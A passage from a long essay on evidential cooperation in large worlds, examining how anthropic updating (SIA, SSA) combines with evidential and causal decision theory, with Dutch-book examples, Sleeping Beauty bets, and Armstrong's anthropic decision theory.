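So far, both types have made the same choice, either to cooperate or to refuse. DiGiovanni doubts ECL because he suspects that choices correlate mainly among agents who share values. He raises this doubt about humans and early AI systems, and he thinks it probably applies to advanced superintelligences too.

His objection doesn't rely on any anthropic framework, but it compounds the effect of the update, because only correlated players count in Treutlein's model. Suppose, in the two-world example, that an agent's own type is c times as strongly correlated with her as the other type is. Without the update, a return of 3 justifies cooperating if c is at most 3. With the update, the same return justifies cooperating only if c is below about 0.6, which means the other type must be more strongly correlated with her than her own type is. If c were 2,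 she would need a return of about 10 with the update.

One reason to expect such an asymmetry is that agents who reason alike usually do so because of similar genes, upbringing or design, which also influence what they value. Oesterheld replies that a decision theory can serve any goal. He imagines a donation game for sadists, in which the prize is time spent torturing someone. If the sadists reason alike, each should cooperate, because this leads to more torture in total, even though a moral person would want them to defect. In principle, therefore, one cannot infer anything about an agent's values from her use of EDT.

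This shows that agents with very different values can reason alike, but not how often they do. Oesterheld accepts that values and decision procedures may be correlated in practice, though he thinks it very unlikely that the correlation is strong enough to make ECL much less important. He looked for such a correlation in a survey of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, where taking one box in Newcomb's problem had a correlation of at most 0.15 with any of the other views he lists. That is mildly reassuring, but ECL needs a much closer similarity than giving the same answer in a survey, because two philosophers can both take one box without either's choice being evidence about the other's.

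Nguyen and Aldred agree with Oesterheld that tiny influences add up over a vast number of agents. They say cooperating is a long shot only if there is a small chance of influencing everyone and a large chance of influencing nobody. Neither point addresses DiGiovanni's objection, which doesn't depend on the number of agents.

They also suggest that even if we can cooperate with only a narrow set of agents, the values of that set might be roughly representative of a much larger one, such as all evolved civilizations. This would be a good answer if the set were narrow for reasons unrelated to values, but it is a poor one if the members reason like us because they have a similar history.

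Nguyen and Aldred's most direct answer is that civilizations with very different practical options can each make the same general commitment, to benefit the values of everyone who takes part in ECL. They are optimistic that this commitment is possible, that many kinds of agents will think of it, and that those agents will be in similar positions when they consider it. Oesterheld had earlier pointed out that if someone acts for a particular reason, her action is evidence only about agents who respond to the same reason. A player called Dennis can't benefit from the policy "cooperate unless your name is Dennis", because nobody else has his reason for adopting it. The argument for a general commitment is the same whatever one's values are, so accepting it may be evidence about agents of every type.

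A commenter on the piece disputes this, arguing that intending to help others later does not guarantee that one will. The agent will later face a specific act that is good for many values but worse than an alternative for her own. The commenter thinks that performing it would be evidence about others facing similar specific choices, not about whether agents in her earlier position made the general commitment. The disagreement is about which decision is correlated with the decisions of others, and none of the formal models resolves it, since they take the correlations as given.

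An agent who accepts the general argument may still act on a different one. Gloor calls this superrationalizing. He imagines a group whose priorities most value systems share, and whose members decide that a crude compromise, in which everyone supports the most popular causes, is good enough. They expect others to reason as crudely, but the crude version appealed to them because it favoured their own values. Their choice is therefore evidence mainly about other groups whose priorities are widely shared. This is a small-scale case of DiGiovanni's worry, and it can arise without anyone noticing.

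Influence may also run in only one direction. Nguyen and Aldred describe a case in which Alice's choice influences Bob's, Bob's influences Charlie's, and Charlie's influences Alice's. They think Alice should help Charlie, whose choice influences hers, because Bob will then probably help the person whose choice influences his, who is Alice. If she helped Bob instead, Bob would help Charlie and she would get nothing. To apply ECL, Alice may therefore need to know the values of agents whose behaviour her choice does not affect.

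The correlation between types could even be negative, so that B is less likely to cooperate if A does. Oesterheld argues that negative correlation can't be widespread. If Ann always does the opposite of Ben, and Ben the opposite of Cat, then Ann and Cat always do the same. In general, if we score cooperation as 1 and defection as 0, the average covariance between pairs of n agents can't be lower than −1/(4(n − 1)), which is close to zero when n is large, but it can be as high as 1/4. This limit is less helpful for a bargain between value systems. If half of all agents share one set of values and always act alike, and the other half always do the opposite, the average covariance is exactly at the lower limit. Each agent is then positively correlated with those who share its values and negatively correlated with everyone else. Nothing suggests that the universe is like this, but the limit doesn't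 rule it out.

DiGiovanni has since written that his argument "basically holds up", although he considers other topics more important. For an agent who uses SIA or wide-class SSA, the argument also has some anthropic support. She has both a certain set of values and a certain way of reasoning, which is evidence that the two go together. Suppose there are equal numbers of types A and B, and she is of type A. She thinks there is a 50% chance that a tenth of each type reasons as she does. She gives a 25% chance to the proportions being 19% of A and 1% of B, and 25% to the reverse. After updating on her own case, she expects about 14% of type A and 6% of type B to reason as she does, so members of her own type are more than twice as likely as members of type B to be correlated with her. Under narrow-class SSA both figures stay at 10%, and she would need another argument to believe that the correlation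 favours her own type.

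## Whether evidential reasoners count their copies twice

Both types were combining an anthropic update with EDT when they refused a bargain that each would have welcomed beforehand. Critics of this combination say it counts the same agents twice. Suppose an agent has observations o, and each world w has prior probability P(w) and contains n_o(w) agents with exactly those observations, each of whom would gain X(w) from some bet. SIA multiplies the probability of w by n_o(w). EDT then multiplies the payoff by n_o(w), because if she takes the bet, she learns that the others take it too. If she cares about the total, she values the bet in proportion to the sum over worlds of P(w) × n_o(w)² × X(w). But before anyone observed anything, a policy of taking the bet after observing o was worth only the sum of P(w) × n_o(w) × X(w).

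### A bet on a calculator

The objection applies even if every possible world has the same population. In an example from Paul Christiano, which DiGiovanni discusses in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, an agent thinks a mathematical statement X has an even chance of being true. She checks it on a calculator that gives a wrong answer 1% of the time, at random, and the display shows that X is true. Someone then offers her a bet that wins $1 if X is true and loses $1,000 if it is false. If she is now 99% confident in X, the bet's expected value is $0.99 − $10 = −$9.01, so it seems obvious that she should refuse.

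Suppose that N copies of her, scattered across a very large universe, have all checked X in this way, and that she wants to maximize their total winnings. If X is true, 0.99N of them saw the same answer she did, and their bets win $0.99N. If X is false, only 0.01N of them saw it, and their bets lose $10N. If she has updated to 99%, the bet is worth 0.99 × 0.99N − 0.01 × 10N, or about +$0.88N, and she accepts. If she has stayed at 50%, it is worth 0.5 × 0.99N − 0.5 × 10N, or about −$4.5N, and she refuses. With the update she would accept odds of up to 9,801 to 1, which is 99 times 99, whereas without it she would accept only up to 99 to 1, the odds that the calculator's reliability warrants.

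Christiano assumes that the agent has impartial values, that many copies of her face the same decision, that she treats uncertainty about mathematics like any other uncertainty, and that she updates her beliefs before working out what each act would indicate. The assumption about mathematics is a convenience, because the argument needs only a fact that is the same for every copy, such as a constant of physics. If each copy were instead betting on a separate coin toss in her own room, 99% of those with a given reading would be right in every possible world, and she would refuse the bet. The other three assumptions are essential. An agent who cared only about her own winnings, or who had no copies, would value the bet at −$9.01 after updating.

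SIA and wide-class SSA both raise her confidence in X to 99%. Narrow-class SSA leaves it at 50%, for the same reason that it kept her from learning anything from her telescope. This does no harm here if she is an impartial follower of EDT. She still bets at the right odds, because 99 times as many copies win if X is true as lose if it is false. A selfish agent can't make up for the missing update in this way. She would value a bet that pays $1 if X is true and loses $50 if it is false at −$24.50 under narrow-class SSA and at +$0.49 under SIA. Under narrow-class SSA she would therefore reject the bet, despite the evidence from a very good calculator.

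The result also depends on which copies her choice is evidence about. Suppose the copies who saw the opposite answer reason as she does, and bet against X if she bets on it. Then, whether X is true or false, 0.99N copies win $1 each and 0.01N lose $1,000 each, for a total of −$9.01N, so she refuses the bet even after updating.

### Sleeping Beauty's bets

The philosopher Rachael Briggs strengthened the charge with a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable when offered but together guarantee a loss. On Sunday, a bookmaker offers Sleeping Beauty a bet that wins her $15.02 on heads and loses her $14.99 on tails, which is slightly favourable. On each awakening, he offers another bet that loses her $19.99 on heads and wins her $5.01 on tails. If she is a thirder who follows EDT, she values this later bet at 1/3 × −$19.99 + 2/3 × $10.02, because on tails she expects to take it on both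 days. The total is just under two cents, so she accepts. She then loses $4.97 overall whether the coin lands heads ($15.02 − $19.99) or tails ($10.02 − $14.99).

An older Dutch book, by Christopher Hitchcock, guarantees a loss for halfers who follow CDT. As *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer 2015) describes it, Beauty takes a bet on Sunday that loses $15 on heads and wins $15 on tails. On each awakening, she takes another that wins $10 on heads and loses $10 on tails. She loses $5 overall whichever way the coin lands. The table shows what the awakening bet in each Dutch book is worth to four kinds of Beauty, leaving out the odd cents. Where the value is zero, adding a cent makes her accept.

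| Chance of heads on waking | Decision theory | Briggs's awakening bet | Hitchcock's awakening bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | EDT | $0 | −$10 |
| 1/3 | CDT | −$3.33 | −$3.33 |
| 1/2 | EDT | −$5 | −$5 |
| 1/2 | CDT | −$7.50 | $0 |

A sure loss doesn't suggest irrationality if the bookmaker is exploiting something that Beauty doesn't know. For example, Hitchcock describes bets that guarantee a thirder a loss only if the bookmaker comes on Monday and stays away on Tuesday. If Beauty knew this plan, she would know from his arrival that it was Monday, and she would refuse the bet. The bets in the table don't require the bookmaker to know anything that Beauty doesn't. He can sleep and wake on her schedule, with the same loss of memory, and she can know his whole strategy in advance.

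Halfers can respond by rejecting CDT. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026), which defends the halfer position, rejects it as unsuitable for this problem.

### An agent that copies itself after winning

Finnveden gives a case with a stranger result. A lottery ticket costs $10 and has a 1% chance of winning $100, so it is worth $1 on average. An agent cares only about how much money a certain charity receives, and it can easily create copies of itself in any state of mind. It considers buying a ticket and, if it wins, creating 1,000 copies with the same evidence it has now. Under SIA, winning has a weight of 0.01 × 1,001 = 10.01 and losing has a weight of 0.99, so an agent with this plan is 91% sure that it wins. EDT values the plan at $91, compared with $10 for donating the price of the ticket.

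The agent's plan affects how many copies share its evidence, so under SIA the plan can raise the agent's probability of having won, even though copying cannot influence the draw. If this is a mistake, "double counting" doesn't quite describe it, because the agent counts the prize only once and the copies receive nothing. Wide-class SSA gives nearly the same answer as SIA if there are very many other observers. Under narrow-class SSA, the probability of winning stays at 1%, because an agent with this evidence exists whether or not the ticket wins.

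DiGiovanni calls this behaviour managing the anthropic news. He agrees that it is counterintuitive, but compares it to what EDT implies in familiar non-anthropic cases, where EDT recommends against an act merely because the act would be a bad sign. He already accepts those implications, but someone who accepts them reluctantly may well see the lottery as a further reason to doubt the combination.

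### Counting once

An agent can avoid these losses by dropping either count. The number of copies affects only her beliefs if she combines SIA with CDT, and only the payoff if she combines narrow-class SSA with EDT. Under both pairings she values a bet in proportion to the sum of P(w) × n_o(w) × X(w), so she accepts the bets that were worth accepting beforehand. Briggs proved that both pairings are immune to Dutch books, implicitly assuming that Beauty has the same information every time she wakes. In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer finds that under CDT, thirders maximize the payout expected beforehand in games where the payoffs from different awakenings add up, whereas halfers sometimes don't.

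CDT never favours cooperating, but a bargainer can still count payoffs as CDT does, crediting each copy with only its own share of what the copies achieve together. In the example with types A and B, the shares are the same −0.7 and +29 that average values gave, so under SIA cooperating is worth +2 to a type A civilization, rather than −37.3. Under narrow-class SSA with EDT it is worth +110. The +2 and +110 are the same result on different scales, since 110 is the expected total for type A, 2 is one civilization's expected share, and there are 55 type A civilizations on average. So SIA leads the two types to refuse only if they count their copies again in the payoff.

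In the example with a lonely world and a crowded one, dividing by the number of copies also changes SIA's results, from +1,820 to +1.73 for total values and from +1.73 to −0.09 for average values. For total values, the prior at which cooperating breaks even under SIA rises from about 1 in 2 million to 1 in 2,001. SIA's results now have the same signs as those under narrow-class SSA, so cooperating is better under both frameworks for total values but not for average values.

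Under wide-class SSA, the right accounting depends on how the population varies between worlds. If every world has the same total population, a world's weight, n_o(w)/n(w), is proportional to its number of copies, and the agent should divide the payoff by that number, as she would under SIA. If her copies make up the same share of the population everywhere, every world has the same weight, and dividing would introduce an error. In the lonely and crowded worlds, which lie between these cases, cooperating is worth +9.1 under wide-class SSA if she uses total values but −0.98 if she divides by the number of copies, so dividing makes her turn down a gamble that was worth taking beforehand. To get the right answer in general, she would have to multiply each payoff by n(w)/n_o(w), which undoes the update. If she neither divides nor multiplies, she is open to a Dutch book of her own, which DiGiovanni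 credits to a 2024 paper by Oesterheld and Conitzer.

### Why someone might keep both

DiGiovanni accepts that a follower of EDT who uses SIA will take both of Briggs's bets if she meets them one at a time, but he denies that this is a mistake. If Beauty can commit herself on Sunday, before she has anything to update on, she sees that the two bets together guarantee a loss and binds herself to take only the Sunday bet. If she can't commit, she wakes up thinking that tails is twice as likely as heads, and the awakening bet is then a good one whether or not she took the Sunday bet. The fact that she could foresee the loss on Sunday is no reason to refuse the bet once Sunday has passed, still less if she never faced a decision on Sunday. DiGiovanni compares this to the view that one should commit in advance to paying in a counterfactual mugging, but shouldn't pay if one first meets the problem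 after the coin has landed.

DiGiovanni also objects to choosing beliefs for their effects on bets. Double counting is a problem only for someone who follows EDT and cares about her copies as much as herself. If double counting were a reason not to update, her opinion about how many civilizations exist would have to change whenever she became more confident in CDT or more selfish. He knows of no other subject on which beliefs should depend on values. He adds that someone who faced only one decision in her life, and so couldn't be exploited over a series of bets, would still need a way to form beliefs.

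A commenter on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* compares combining SIA with EDT to mixing purple paint. The red can go in before or after the blue, but adding it both times gives the wrong colour. DiGiovanni replies that SIA concerns what to believe and EDT concerns what to do, so they aren't two ways of doing the same job. He adds that he isn't trying to match the bets that would have looked best beforehand, so he doesn't consider the result a mistake.

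In a later essay, *How to not do decision theory backwards* (2026), DiGiovanni argues that a strong feeling that an act is right is not itself a reason for the act, though it may help us find one. He imagines a friend who plays an unfamiliar dice game because it feels right, and then chooses probabilities that make the game profitable. By this standard, one can't reject SIA merely because it seems obvious that the agent should refuse the calculator bet. The essay is less effective against the Dutch books, because "Don't follow a plan that is certain to lose" is a general principle, not a feeling about one case, and many people find it compelling. But people can disagree about whether the principle applies to a series of choices made at different times, or only to the options available at one time. DiGiovanni takes the second view, and the betting examples can't settle the disagreement, because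 they are persuasive only to someone who already holds the first.

Commitment is less useful to a bargainer than to Beauty, because a civilization already knows its values by the time it can commit. DiGiovanni recommends committing based on one's beliefs at the time, which already include the update. A type A civilization that uses SIA with EDT would therefore value cooperating at −37.3 and commit to refusing. It could have obtained the +110 only by committing before it learned its type.

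Another commenter points out that agents who expect their future selves to update will often prefer to bind them not to update. Most decisions in the universe may then be made by agents who stopped updating long ago, and the commenter finds it odd that so few agents would do what is supposedly correct. DiGiovanni does not see this as a problem because, unlike him, those agents had predecessors who bound them. But if the commenter is right about how common such agents are, an agent who still updates reasons differently from most of her potential partners, which weakens the correlation ECL relies on.

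### What the optimality result requires

The best-developed argument for the two pairings is a theorem of Oesterheld and Conitzer, which builds on earlier work by Piccione and Rubinstein. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) restate it in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* for games in which a single player may forget what she has already done. They pair CDT with generalized thirding, which weights each history by how often it puts the player in her present situation, as SIA does. They pair EDT with generalized double halving, under which it matters only whether a history puts her there at all, as under narrow-class SSA. A player who uses either pairing never has a reason to depart from a plan that is best as judged from the start of the game.

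The right pairing of decision theory and anthropic framework allows the best plan but doesn't guarantee it, just as cooperation was only one of many equilibria in Treutlein's model. In one of their games, a player chooses between left, right and a third option, and can't tell whether she has already chosen once. She earns 5 for going left, then right, then choosing X. She earns 1 for going right immediately and then choosing Y, and nothing otherwise. Her best plan is to choose left or right at random and then X, which earns 1.25 on average. But suppose she follows EDT with double halving and expects to go right and then choose Y, for a payoff of 1. Changing what she does in either situation alone wouldn't help, so she has no reason to change her plan. A follower of CDT with thirding can even keep choosing the third option, which earns nothing, because a single departure from it is never enough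 to earn the 5.

According to DiGiovanni, the proof for EDT with narrow-class SSA also has two conditions. First, the agents in one's exact epistemic situation must be the same agents who act exactly as one does. Second, one must care about their payoffs as much as one's own. Parties to ECL who have the same type and total values meet the second condition, since they want the same good and don't mind where it occurs, but the first is harder to meet.

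### Agents who act alike but know different things

In Conitzer's own Dutch book, Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday. One coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black, and another determines whether Tuesday's is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. Before the experiment she can pay 20 for a bet that returns 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. In every white or black room she can pay 24 for a bet that returns 33 if Tuesday's room is not grey. If she takes every bet, she loses 2 whatever happens. If Tuesday's room is grey, she gains 22 on the first bet and loses 24 on the bet she made on Monday. If it is not, she loses 20 on the first bet and gains 9 on each of the other two.

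If she wakes in a white room, three of the four possible results of the coin tosses remain. Each puts her in a white room exactly once, so halfers and thirders agree that each has a probability of 1/3. The chance that Tuesday's room is not grey is therefore 2/3. Under CDT she expects a return of 22 on a stake of 24 and refuses the bet. Under EDT, accepting in a white room is evidence that she also accepts in a black one, since only the colour differs. She values the bet at 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = +4 and takes it. Conitzer explains that she is using a biased sample of black rooms. She counts those in which the bet wins, but she has ruled out the case in which it loses, where Monday's room is black and Tuesday's is grey. Narrow-class SSA only rules out that one case here, but this is enough to cause the loss.

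She could avoid this result by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one. Conitzer finds this implausible, because if we see Kim being kind to a person on her left, we expect her to be kind to people on her right as well.

The argument also works without amnesia. Conitzer replaces Beauty with two psychological twins who bet from a joint account, one waking only in white rooms and the other only in black ones, and they lose money in the same way. He is more cautious about this version, because rational agents can jointly produce an outcome they all dislike, as in the prisoner's dilemma. But the twins, unlike the prisoners, want the same thing. Like the parties to ECL, they are separate agents with different information and correlated choices.

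Narrow-class SSA avoids this Dutch book in a large universe. Suppose very many such experiments take place, each with its own toss for Monday's room, but a single toss settles whether Tuesday's rooms are grey in all of them. There are people in white rooms and people in black rooms whichever way that toss lands, so a follower of EDT who uses narrow-class SSA can rule nothing out, and the odds stay even. Accepting is worth 1/2 × 18 − 1/2 × 24 = −3 per experiment, so she refuses. Under SIA or wide-class SSA, she still thinks Tuesday's rooms are twice as likely not to be grey as to be grey, so she accepts.

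In a small universe, cooperation can fail even when the parties want different things. Suppose the universe contains ten civilizations, which are equally likely to be all of type A or all of type B. Each can give up 1 unit of what its own type values to provide 3 units of what the other type values. Beforehand, universal cooperation has an expected value of (−10 + 30)/2 = +10 by each type's values, because type B civilizations would produce what type A values even if no type A civilization existed. But whichever type exists knows that the other doesn't, so it expects to lose 10 units by cooperating. Under every anthropic framework, the civilizations rule out the world that made the deal worthwhile, so they all refuse. This can't happen if the universe is large enough to contain both types either way.

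### Agents who know the same things but may act differently

DiGiovanni gives an example in which EDT with narrow-class SSA undercounts. Ten people enter a room, and a coin is tossed. If it lands heads, one person chosen at random gets a red jacket, and if it lands tails, they all do. Anyone in a red jacket may accept a deal that pays $(1 + C) on heads and loses $1 on tails. Judged before the toss, accepting is a good policy only if C is more than 9, because ten people lose on tails and only one wins on heads.

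When people's choices are partly correlated, EDT gives the wrong answer under both narrow-class SSA and SIA. Let r be the amount by which one person's accepting raises each other person's chance of accepting, and suppose that everyone cares about the total. The correct rule is to accept if C is more than 9. Under narrow-class SSA the odds stay even, so a follower of EDT accepts if 1 + C > 1 + 9r, or C > 9r. This is correct if r is 1, but if r is 0.5 she accepts whenever C is above 4.5, which is too low. Under SIA she accepts if C > 9 + 90r. This is correct if r is 0, but if r is 0.5 she accepts only when C is above 54, which is too high.

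ECL assumes weak correlations, but it also assumes large numbers, so the pairing of EDT with narrow-class SSA still works. Suppose that 1,000 people get red jackets on heads and 10,000 on tails, and that r is 1%. A follower of EDT then counts herself and 1% of the others, or about 11 people on heads and 101 on tails. The ratio is 9.2 to 1, close to the correct 10 to 1, and with a thousand times as many people it is almost exactly 10 to 1. She needs only the ratio, so counting a small fraction of the people is enough, provided that the fraction is the same in both cases. Under SIA she would still multiply by ten a second time.

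The remaining difficulty is that a partner with different values may respond differently to the same reasons. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) study agents who are correlated but aren't copies. If an agent cooperates with probability p, she expects another to cooperate with probability F(p), where F can be almost any function. The other agent's aims enter the model only through F, so they may differ from hers. Cooper and colleagues prove that if F is differentiable, some assignment of beliefs about who one is always makes the ex ante optimal policy acceptable under CDT.

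These beliefs can be peculiar. In one example, Dorothea and her twin Theodora face a prisoner's dilemma in which Theodora chooses twice. For a certain F, Theodora behaves as though, at each choice, she ran three simulations of Dorothea and copied the majority with probability 5/6. Dorothea should then assign probability 6/7 to being one of six simulations inside Theodora's mind, even if Theodora is not simulating anyone. DiGiovanni's complaint about fitting beliefs to decisions applies fully here. The method also fails for some discontinuous functions, such as one where the other agent cooperates only if p is exactly 1.

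Cooper and colleagues take F as given, but for a bargainer F is the main unknown. If DiGiovanni is right that choices correlate mainly among agents who share values, F is nearly flat for everyone else, and cooperation won't be worthwhile however she counts copies. If the difference in correlation is less extreme, how she counts does matter. In the example with types A and B, the update greatly reduced how large this difference could be before cooperation stopped being worthwhile, but only because agents also counted their copies in the payoff. If they count their copies only once, the original limit returns, even under SIA.

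## Deciding without anthropic probabilities

An agent who chooses one policy for all her copies doesn't have to decide how often to count them. She gives each possible world the probability it had before anyone in it observed anything, works out what each policy would achieve there, and picks the one with the best expected result. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) develops this idea into anthropic decision theory (ADT). ADT determines which bets Sleeping Beauty should accept, but not what she should believe about the coin. Which bets she should accept depends on how much she cares about the other people in her position.

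Armstrong doubts that the usual arguments can settle what Beauty should believe. If researchers repeat the experiment many times, the coin lands heads in half of the experiments, but only a third of the awakenings follow heads, and it isn't clear which frequency matters. The Dutch book arguments depend on an unstated assumption about how much the copies value one another. *Anthropics and Fermi* makes a similar point about scoring rules, which penalize people for inaccurate probabilities. Suppose Beauty gives heads a probability of h, and her penalty on each awakening is (1 − h)² if the coin landed heads and h² if it landed tails. She should choose 1/3 if she wants to minimize the expected sum of the penalties, because tails produces two of them, but 1/2 if she wants to minimize the expected average penalty per awakening.

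### What Beauty should pay for a coupon

Suppose that whenever Beauty wakes, someone offers her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If all her profits go to a single cause, she can work out on Sunday whether her later selves should buy at a price of £x. On heads they buy one coupon and lose £x. On tails they buy two and gain £2(1 − x). The expected profit in pounds is ½[2(1 − x) − x] = 1 − 3x/2, so they should buy at any price below £2/3. A believer in SIA who considered only the coupon in front of her would pay the same. Someone who adds up the welfare of all the copies also reaches this price.

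If Beauty instead regards the awakenings as different people and cares about their average profit, the second coupon doesn't change that average. The expected average is ½(1 − x) − ½x, so she should pay up to £1/2, as a believer in SSA would.

Armstrong derives these prices from three principles. The first is that an agent can commit her future selves to a decision, unless they will have forgotten the commitment or will have different preferences. This applies to Beauty on Sunday, but some versions of the problem have no Sunday, because the experimenter creates one person or two. The second principle is therefore that the history of a problem doesn't matter if the agents, choices, consequences and probabilities are the same. Armstrong supports this by imagining that Beauty has also forgotten her life before Monday. She would have no reason to pay to get those memories back, because they wouldn't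 help her decide.

He needs the third principle only for selfish agents. Under this principle, two situations call for the same decision if the agents can make the same combinations of choices, with the same results for each of them. To apply it, he calls the two possible people Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. If the coin lands heads, only one of them exists, and it is equally likely to be either. If it lands tails, both exist. The table shows what buying at price x is worth by Sleeping Beauty's values.

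| World | Prior probability | Total values | Average values | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Sleeping Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 2 − 2x | 1 − x | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| Highest acceptable price | | £2/3 | £1/2 | £2/3 | £1/2 |

A physically selfish agent cares only about the person with her own body, so a world without that person doesn't matter to her. A psychologically selfish agent cares about whoever has her mind on heads, but not about the second copy on tails. The first attitude leads to the same bets as SIA, and the second to the same bets as SSA. Armstrong concludes that selfishness is not a stable concept. A follower of CDT could also reject the third principle, because it assumes that the copies choose together. Armstrong replies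 that selfish agents would all benefit if everyone followed it. That gives a selfish agent a reason to want others to follow the principle, but she may still prefer to make an exception for herself.

The reference class also has a counterpart in ADT. If Beauty's average includes Ω people outside the experiment, the most she should pay is 2(1 + Ω)/(4 + 3Ω) pounds. That is 50p with no outsiders, about 65p with ten, and almost 67p with very many. SSA also moved towards the thirder's answer as the reference class grew. In ADT, choosing whom to include means deciding whose welfare matters, which an agent can at least try to do by examining her own values.

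### Agents who aren't identical

Identical copies know that they will decide alike, but the parties to a bargain may not know this. Armstrong therefore defines a linking, a restriction on the combinations of decisions two agents could reach. A linking is self-confirming if the agents make it true by believing it. If two copies in a prisoner's dilemma believe that they will choose alike, they both cooperate, which makes the belief true. If they believe that they will choose differently, they both defect, which makes it false. An agent using anthropic decision theory (ADT) accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent who would do the same, then maximizes expected utility using the prior probabilities of the worlds.

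In one example, each of the two possible Beauties has an independent 50% chance of liking the coupon's colour. If she likes it, the coupon is worth 5p more to her. At any price below about 67p or above about 72p, the Beauties make the same decision whether or not they like the colour, so the assumption that they will decide alike is self-confirming. Between those prices, only a Beauty who liked the colour would buy, so the assumption is not self-confirming.

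Several linkings may be self-confirming at once. One is CDT's assumption that everyone decides independently. The agents may also disagree about which linking is best, because each can favour a different division of the gains. Armstrong sets this problem aside by assuming one agreed way to divide them. Agents with different values therefore need a theory of bargaining before they can use ADT.

### The presumptuous philosopher places a bet

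Armstrong's version of the presumptuous philosopher compares a universe of a trillion observers with one of a trillion trillion trillion. Armstrong supposes that there is one such philosopher in the smaller universe and a trillion trillion in the larger, because SIA counts only people in the philosopher's position. If each universe contained exactly one, the philosopher would have no reason to favour the larger.

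A philosopher with total values should bet on the larger universe at odds of a trillion trillion to one, because a trillion trillion philosophers will win if he is right. A psychologically selfish philosopher should accept only even odds, because he gains nothing from the others' winnings. By Armstrong's analysis, a physically selfish one would bet as SIA recommends. Armstrong considers the first philosopher's bet no stranger than any other case of maximizing expected utility with huge payoffs and tiny probabilities. Many people find those cases strange too, but the philosopher no longer has to claim to know more about physics than the physicists do.

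Armstrong treats the doomsday argument in the same way. Suppose event X would ensure humanity's survival, and an unrelated event Y is equally probable. Someone who cares about average welfare can choose a coupon that pays £1 if X happens or one that pays £1 if Y happens. The second is better, because it may pay out in a world with fewer people, where £1 raises the average more. With Neal's figures of 10^11 and 10^14 people, and a probability of one half for each event, the second coupon is worth about 500 times as much as the first. Her choice follows from her values and would be the same if she were sure of the probabilities, although an observer might think that she expected doom.

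### When ADT and SIA recommend the same acts

With total values, ADT weights a payoff of X(w) per copy by P(w) × n_o(w), the prior probability of the world times the number of copies. SIA gives the same weight if the agent then considers only her own payoff. The table shows what Beauty would pay for the coupon if she has total values, for each combination of probability and way of counting payoffs.

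| Probability of tails | Counts one coupon | Counts every copy's coupon |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (SSA) | £1/2 | £2/3 |
| 2/3 (SIA) | £2/3 | £4/5 |

ADT agrees with SIA only if Beauty counts the effect of her decision once. If she uses SIA and also counts the second coupon, she will pay up to 80p, although on Sunday she would have wanted to pay no more than 67p. Two combinations of probability and counting method lead to the same price, so an observer can't work out from her bets which probability she accepts.

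The agreement also requires that the agents linked to her are exactly those who share her observations. This condition failed in the earlier example of a region with 1,000 planets, because most of the agents who reasoned alike had evolved on planets unlike Earth.

If she values an average, her bets depend on whom she averages over. If she averages over the people who share her observations, the number of copies cancels and she bets as narrow-class SSA recommends. If she averages over all observers, the weight on w is P(w) × n_o(w)/n(w), and she bets as she would if she used wide-class SSA and counted only her own payoff.

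Even if SIA and ADT use the same weights, an agent who considers one decision at a time may settle on a worse policy. In the example of Dorothea and her twin Theodora, who chose twice, Cooper and colleagues find that Dorothea does best to cooperate with a probability of about 0.88, which gives her an expected payoff of about 2.19. A follower of CDT with the corresponding beliefs about who she is could adopt this policy, but she could also settle on cooperating with a probability of 0.36, which is worth about 1.68, the lowest of any policy. She could settle there because no single choice looks better than another if she expects to follow that policy everywhere else. ADT avoids this problem because it compares whole policies.

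Tewolde and colleagues prove that finding the best advance policy is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. This holds even in some games where the player can never tell one decision from another. By contrast, the policies that satisfy a thirder who follows CDT are those that no small change improves to first order, and standard methods of gradual improvement can search for them. SIA with CDT is therefore something like a local search for the policy that ADT requires.

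### Dividing the gains before learning one's type

Under ADT, types A and B both accept the bargain they had refused. The two worlds keep their prior probabilities of one half, so cooperating is worth +110 to each type on total values. On average values it is worth half of (−0.7 + 29), or about +14. But in the example with a lonely world and a crowded one, ADT favours cooperating on total values and not on average values. Both results assume that each type's decision is linked to the other's. If only members of the same type decide alike, everyone loses by cooperating, whatever probabilities they use, so ADT doesn't answer DiGiovanni's objection.

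The parties must also agree on how much to do for each other, which can depend on what they have already learned. In an example from Oesterheld, two agents will share control of a distant cake machine. The first likes strawberry cake twice as much as vanilla, and the second has the opposite preference. Each can send some cake to herself or 20% more to the other. On the first day they don't know which flavour the machine makes, so their positions are symmetrical and they agree to maximize the sum of their utilities. On the second day they learn that it makes vanilla.

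Suppose both flavours are equally likely, and an agent who keeps her cake gets one unit, worth 2 to her if it is her favourite and 1 if it isn't. Under the original agreement, the second agent gets all the vanilla, which is 2.2 units worth 4.4 to her, and the first agent gets nothing. The first agent would now prefer to give her own utility twice the weight. Both would then send cake to each other, so the first would get cake worth 1.2 to her and the second would get cake worth 2.4. But if they always changed the weights this way, each would expect only 1.8 on the first day, compared with 2.2 if they kept the original weights and 1.5 if they never cooperated.

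Oesterheld concludes that they should commit to the first day's weights, which he calls updateless because they don't change when new information shows who will benefit. He doubts that new information would change the weights in ECL much anyway, since learning that a compromise is bad for one's values in this universe reveals little about other universes. But information that did change the weights could be harmful, so he wants potential cooperators to become updateless before they encounter it.

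### Agreements between possible agents

A more radical proposal sets the weights before any agent exists. In a 2017 series of posts on acausal trade, Armstrong discusses a "pre-existence" deal, in which all possible agents agree to maximize one joint utility function based on a prior over the values that agents might have. The deal forbids agents from favouring their own values merely because they exist.

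Armstrong's main objection is that such a deal never benefits anyone able to accept it. Suppose a reliable informant tells you that you had an even chance of being born with radically different values, which you find stupid. An agreement to promote both sets of values might have been a good gamble beforehand, but you already exist with the values you have. If you agreed now, you would have to promote values you find stupid and would get nothing in return. Armstrong compares the deal to insurance against never existing, which always arrives too late.

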